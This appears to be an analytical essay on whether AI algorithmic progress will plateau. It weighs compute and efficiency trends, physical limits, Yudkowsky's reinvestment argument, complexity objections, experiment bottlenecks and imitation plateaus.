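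In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a leading AI lab, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). At the end of November, DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited Gemini's recovery to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.

Both statements can be true. In the equation, research input can rise a great deal while efficiency keeps growing at the same rate, if further gains become harder to find as quickly as input rises. AI would then be contributing to progress without speeding it up. A company might also automate most steps of a project but still have to wait for the rest, such as long experiments or human decisions.

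The Epoch Capabilities Index cannot distinguish these explanations. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and that Gemini was closer to the leading models than at any time since February. But the score reflects algorithms, data and computation together, so Google could have caught up by finding better methods, by adopting methods its rivals already used, or by spending more.

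### Why a steady trend cannot show how far off a plateau is

Suppose efficiency follows an S-shaped curve towards a fixed ceiling, and its growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling it has reached. Far below the ceiling, efficiency grows sixfold a year. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only 1 percent, so efficiency still grows 5.9-fold a year. About 16 months later, it reaches 10 percent of the ceiling and is growing fivefold a year. An estimate with a range of 1 to 50 is too imprecise to show either change. The trend would still look healthy when efficiency could improve at most tenfold more.

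Rising research budgets can also hide steeply diminishing returns. Suppose r is 0.5, λ is 1, and research input grows fourfold every year. Efficiency then doubles every year, with no visible slowdown. If research input stops growing, the next doubling takes about 2.2 years and the one after that about 8.7 years, even though r hasn't changed.

A trend can also speed up. Ho and colleagues calculated that a September 2024 forecast extrapolated from past progress would have been slightly too low, because reasoning models arrived just afterwards. When they searched the historical data for changes of pace, they found that capability had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. But their method also detected accelerations in an average of 38 percent of simulated histories that contained none.

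A better test would hold computation and research input constant and check whether new methods still bring gains at several scales and for several designs. If the gains shrank in every case, that would be good evidence that people were running out of the kinds of methods they know how to look for. It would not prove that nothing better exists, just as decades of failed searches for a faster 3-SAT algorithm did not prove that there isn't one.

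## What would follow for the ceiling on agent performance?

Suppose engineers run out of worthwhile improvements to the learning program and every developer uses the same final version. Agents that run it could still get better, because their performance also depends on how much computation they have, what they have learned and how well they work together.

### Progress with a fixed algorithm

Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation each year, and that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would multiply computation by 3.75 a year, or by about 550,000 over a decade, even without better algorithms. If the capability scale that Ho and colleagues fitted still held with that much more computation, capability would rise by nearly four times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

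Losing algorithmic gains would mainly affect costs. Genewein and colleagues expect better hardware and algorithms to cut the cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. With better hardware alone, it would still cost about $17 million.

An agent can also improve by producing its own data. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without any change to its code. Its search found better moves than its neural network would have chosen alone, the network learned from those moves, and the improved network guided the next search. Language models can do something similar if they spend extra computation improving their answers and a later model learns from the results, but training on unimproved answers can make models worse.

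Experience also helps, because methods learned on past problems shorten the search for new solutions. Achille and Soatto note that classical measures of information don't capture this benefit. For example, a mathematics textbook contains nothing new by those measures for a program that can try every possible proof. Kaarel and Byrnes disagree about how much these methods matter, but both accept that a finite program can learn them.

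Cooperation adds to this. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for food, even with all the right books. Copies of an AI can divide work as people do, and they can also share skills exactly, which people cannot. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) uses a 1999 chess game to illustrate how much exact sharing could matter. Garry Kasparov played against a "World Team" of people who voted on each move, typically about 5,000 of them. The team played far better than its best individual members, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. The result might have been different if the team's best player could have copied a full understanding of the position to everyone else. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the evidence.

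Adding copies has its own diminishing returns. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that must happen one after another, even a million copies can finish it at most ten times as fast as one. It is also unclear how much identical agents gain from working together, since human groups benefit partly from their members' differences.

The final algorithm would still matter, because some designs cannot use more resources. MC-AIXI with a 32-bit memory will never learn a pattern that depends on something 40 bits back, however fast its computer is.

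### Limits that would remain

Some tasks leave no room for improvement. In noughts and crosses, a small program can check every possible game and never lose. Against a perfect opponent, both that program and a computer the size of a planet would draw. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but Genewein and colleagues expect that even a superintelligence could not prove its play perfect, because there are too many possible games to search.

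Chance sets another limit. A roulette wheel with 37 pockets pays 35 to 1 on a single number, so a gambler loses an average of 1/37 of each bet. If the wheel is fair and the gambler has to bet before the ball is launched, intelligence makes no difference. A gambler who can measure the speeds of the wheel and the ball before betting closes may do better, because some of what looked like chance came from missing information.

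Often an agent cannot get the information it needs. If a terminal locks after three wrong guesses at a random 20-bit password, any agent that knows nothing about the password has about a 1 in 350,000 chance of guessing it. Better instruments do not always help much. If the errors in a weather forecast doubled every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten days.

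Other problems take a long time to compute whatever the method. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of 100 discs takes at least 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 moves. A computer doing 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 40,000 years just to list them. This minimum is proven, unlike the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But a short calculation gives any single move in the list, so the limit applies only when someone needs the whole list.

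Physics limits how quickly agents can communicate and how much they can compute with a given amount of energy. A signal needs at least 0.067 seconds to travel halfway around the Earth's surface. In that time, a 3-gigahertz processor completes 200 million cycles, so copies of an agent on opposite sides of the planet cannot work together as closely as the parts of one machine.

### How much room physics leaves

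In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how much further effective compute could grow. They call it a rough research note and exclude limits that people might impose, such as regulation.

| Source of growth | Possible increase | How they reach the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | About 10¹³ | A factor of 10⁵ to match the efficiency of human learning, and 10⁴ to 10¹² beyond that |
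| Better chips | About 10⁶ | From 10¹³ operations per joule today to about 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | About 10⁵ | AI's share of electricity grows 100-fold and the energy supply about 3,000-fold |
| More chips, using all the sun's energy | A further 10⁹ | Solar power collected in space |

The figure for better chips comes from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy to erase one bit. Davidson and colleagues assume about ten erasures per operation. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might allow larger gains.

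The software figure is the least certain. Davidson and colleagues compared the 10²⁴ operations they attribute to a human lifetime of learning with the 10²⁹ they expected for training GPT-6, and assumed that an operation is equally useful in both. But according to Kaplan, Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. If those models are as capable as the GPT-6 that Davidson and colleagues had in mind, the same method implies that matching human learning would take less than a 100-fold improvement. The midpoint for all software gains then falls from 10¹³ to below 10¹⁰, so part of the room for improvement may already have been used.

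Even if software stopped improving today, the other estimates would leave room for computation on Earth to grow by a factor of 10¹¹. At 3.75-fold growth a year, it would reach that limit in about 19 years. However, a large increase in computation can bring a much smaller increase in performance. If the reducible loss falls as effective compute to the power of −0.05, a 10¹¹-fold increase in compute removes only 72 percent of that loss.

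### What happens when intelligence is reinvested

Yudkowsky asks how much an AI gains when it uses each improvement to make further ones. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. Suppose each unit of improvement to an AI leads to k more units. If k stays at 0.5, one initial unit leads to a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 units. If k stays at 0.9, the total is 10. If k is above 1, the total keeps growing until something lowers k.

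A small difference in k near 1 can therefore matter more than a large difference elsewhere. In the first artificial reactor, in 1942, k was only 1.0006, but the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Over the 28 minutes before the physicists shut it down, the number grew roughly 16,000-fold.

Yudkowsky thinks k could be well above 1 for AI, citing human evolution as evidence. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzees' brains, so the large difference in their abilities did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware. The increase in size also suggests that better brain algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, the brain, which consumes about a fifth of the body's energy, could have shrunk as its algorithms became more efficient.

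This evidence concerns the path up to human intelligence, and returns might fall sharply above it. Yudkowsky considers the objection that humans owe most of their success to language and writing, which let knowledge accumulate, and that a species can make that gain only once. He replies that humans may have barely begun to benefit from shared knowledge, since they still cannot copy a skill from one brain to another. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses more recent evidence to argue that automated research could overcome diminishing returns in software.

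Yudkowsky accepts that changes to an AI's code will eventually reach a ceiling. His argument only requires that the AI first becomes able to develop much faster ways of building things. His main example is an AI that learns to predict protein structures and then uses custom proteins to build molecular machines. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since become superhuman at this kind of prediction, but such machines did not quickly follow. Solving the intellectual part of a problem can therefore leave most of the practical work undone, though AlphaFold is a specialised program and does not show what a general superintelligence could do with the same ability.

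### Approximate answers and small advantages

The writer Ramez Naam has argued that computational complexity makes runaway improvement unlikely. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could design a mind only 1.4 times as intelligent as those designers, which is 70 percent of the AI's own level.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern, answers that such an AI could copy itself to produce a successor at 100 percent of its own level. Naam's calculation also assumes a fixed amount of computation, but an AI that needs more for its next improvement may be able to get it.

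Gwern argues more broadly that a problem can be hard in theory without limiting an agent much in practice. In the travelling salesman problem, researchers had by 2007 found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible tour. A delivery company would gain very little from the perfect tour. An agent can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot can follow barcodes on the floor, so it doesn't need human-level vision.

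Small advantages can also add up. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, to Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at 2882. The standard rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 percent per game. If this were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches. The calculation ignores draws, which are common in chess, but repeated competition still turns a moderate advantage into near-certain victory.

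These replies work best when a nearly perfect answer is nearly as useful as a perfect one. They do not help with a password, where one wrong digit keeps the terminal locked, or with a fair roulette wheel, where no gambler has an advantage. Gwern's essay therefore refutes the claim that complexity theory makes AI weak, but it doesn't show that every important problem has a good approximation.

### Waiting for experiments and data

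In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's view that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. A self-driving car or an agent that books travel has to learn from its failures in real situations. Developers have to wait for data on these failures, and people may not want to be test subjects while the system still makes mistakes.

More copies can shorten some of these waits. Suppose a certain kind of driving failure happens once in 100 million miles and engineers need to see it ten times. A thousand cars that each drive 100,000 miles a year would take ten years on average, while 10,000 cars would take one. But if researchers want to know what a drug does after five years, they have to wait five years, however many patients they enrol. If a project consists of five years of thinking followed by five years of trials, even infinitely fast thinking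 would only halve its length.

Genewein and colleagues add that AI may be limited by a lack of new concepts. They ask what a language model could discover if its training text were as large as today's but contained only science from before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to work out general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as calculus and universal gravitation. If so, AI might have to form new concepts from raw observations and test them no faster than real experiments allow. This is a thought experiment rather than a result, and it leaves open how much an AI could do if it could also run experiments.

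Research may also become harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If a fixed AI algorithm could do the research and computation grew 3.75-fold a year, 18 times as many copies could run after a little over two years. However, the copies would still share the same laboratories and instruments.

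The argument that slow experiments hold back progress is strong for medicine, engineering and anything else that people have to test in the world, but much weaker for mathematics and software, where a computer can check many results at once. The argument is also mainly about speed. A ten-year wait for data delays an improvement but does not make it impossible, so slow progress alone is poor evidence that agents are close to their limits.

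### A pause that looks like a ceiling

Progress could also stop for a while because today's methods lack an important ingredient. Kosoy calls one version of this an "imitation plateau", where an AI that learns to imitate people might come close to human intelligence without people's general learning ability.

Imitating a person may be easier than learning about the world directly. Many learning methods work well only if the truth is among the possibilities they consider. With enough computation, a human mind could be one of those possibilities, while the whole world is far too complex to be one. Such a learner could therefore copy human reasoning, including people's ability to cope with a world they cannot fully model, even though its own learning method lacks that ability.

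Such an AI could do many people's jobs. It could also exceed individual people in some ways, for example by thinking faster or always performing as well as they do on a good day. But more computation would not easily take it far beyond the people it imitates. This could look like the end of progress in algorithms, although a single missing insight might restart it.

The plateau might be short. Training usually takes much more computation than running the finished model, so a developer that could train the first human-level imitators could probably also run them at faster than human speed. The imitators could then help find what is missing. Kosoy accepts this but describes ways the plateau could last longer. Imitating a skilled AI researcher may take specialised data that is scarce, and imitating long stretches of coherent thought may take much more data than imitating short ones.

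AI was not on a general plateau of this kind in late 2026. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for succeeding rather than for resembling people. The 3-SAT algorithm that a Claude model found went beyond what human experts had achieved. A plateau remains more plausible for work where success is hard to check, because developers have to rely more on human examples.

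One way to tell an imitation plateau from a true ceiling would be to vary the examples. If a model that learns from weaker chess players stops improving at a lower level than one that learns from grandmasters, the examples are limiting it. If models stop at the same level whatever examples they learn from, something else must be limiting them, such as the algorithm, the amount of computation or the task.

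### How the consequences depend on where progress stops

Algorithms could stop improving at a level far above today's methods, or close to them. Or the best core algorithm may already be some years old, with later changes adding little and recent progress coming from data and computation. The table compares these cases. "Fixed" computation means that the world's stock of AI hardware no longer grows.

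| Where algorithms stop improving | Computation | Self-improvement | Gap between rival developers | Usefulness of one theory for all advanced agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above today's methods | Growing | Can continue for a long time through both software and hardware | Can widen if the leader keeps its methods secret | Limited if it describes today's designs, which may soon be out of date |
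| Far above today's methods | Fixed | Depends on software, and speeds up only if returns are high enough | Depends mostly on who has the best methods | Same, but the theory must also explain how to use scarce computation |
| Near today's methods | Growing | Soon depends on chips, data and experience | Shifts towards who has more chips, energy and data | High if developers settle on one design |
| Near today's methods | Fixed | A short burst, then slower gains from data and experience | Narrows in methods, but unequal hardware and data remain | High if developers settle on one design |
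| Below today's methods | Growing | Already depends on chips, data and experience | Follows spending and access to data | High, and researchers can test the theory on existing systems |
| Below today's methods | Fixed | Slow, except where better data or experience helps | Small between developers with similar hardware and data | High, and researchers can test the theory on existing systems |

While algorithms improve sixfold a year, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs six times as much computation to match the leader. Once algorithms stop improving, the slower developer can catch up in methods by learning the last important one, but a leader with ten times as much hardware keeps that advantage. If the slower developer's hardware grows 3.75-fold a year, it would need about 21 months to reach the leader's present level, and the leader's hardware would have grown by then too.

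The last column matters to Kosoy, who wants a general mathematical theory of agents. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that experiments alone cannot tell us with confidence how a system will behave at a new scale or with a new design. Kosoy compares such a theory to the concepts of heat, work and entropy, which help engineers think about engines even when they do no calculations.

A theory of the final algorithm would serve this purpose well if all advanced agents used that algorithm. But several designs could turn out to be equally good, as BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq show in theory, and each might then need its own analysis. Agents with the same algorithm can also learn different things. We could use the theory to work out how quickly such agents learn and which mistakes they can recover from, but we would still have to examine each agent to find out what it had learned.
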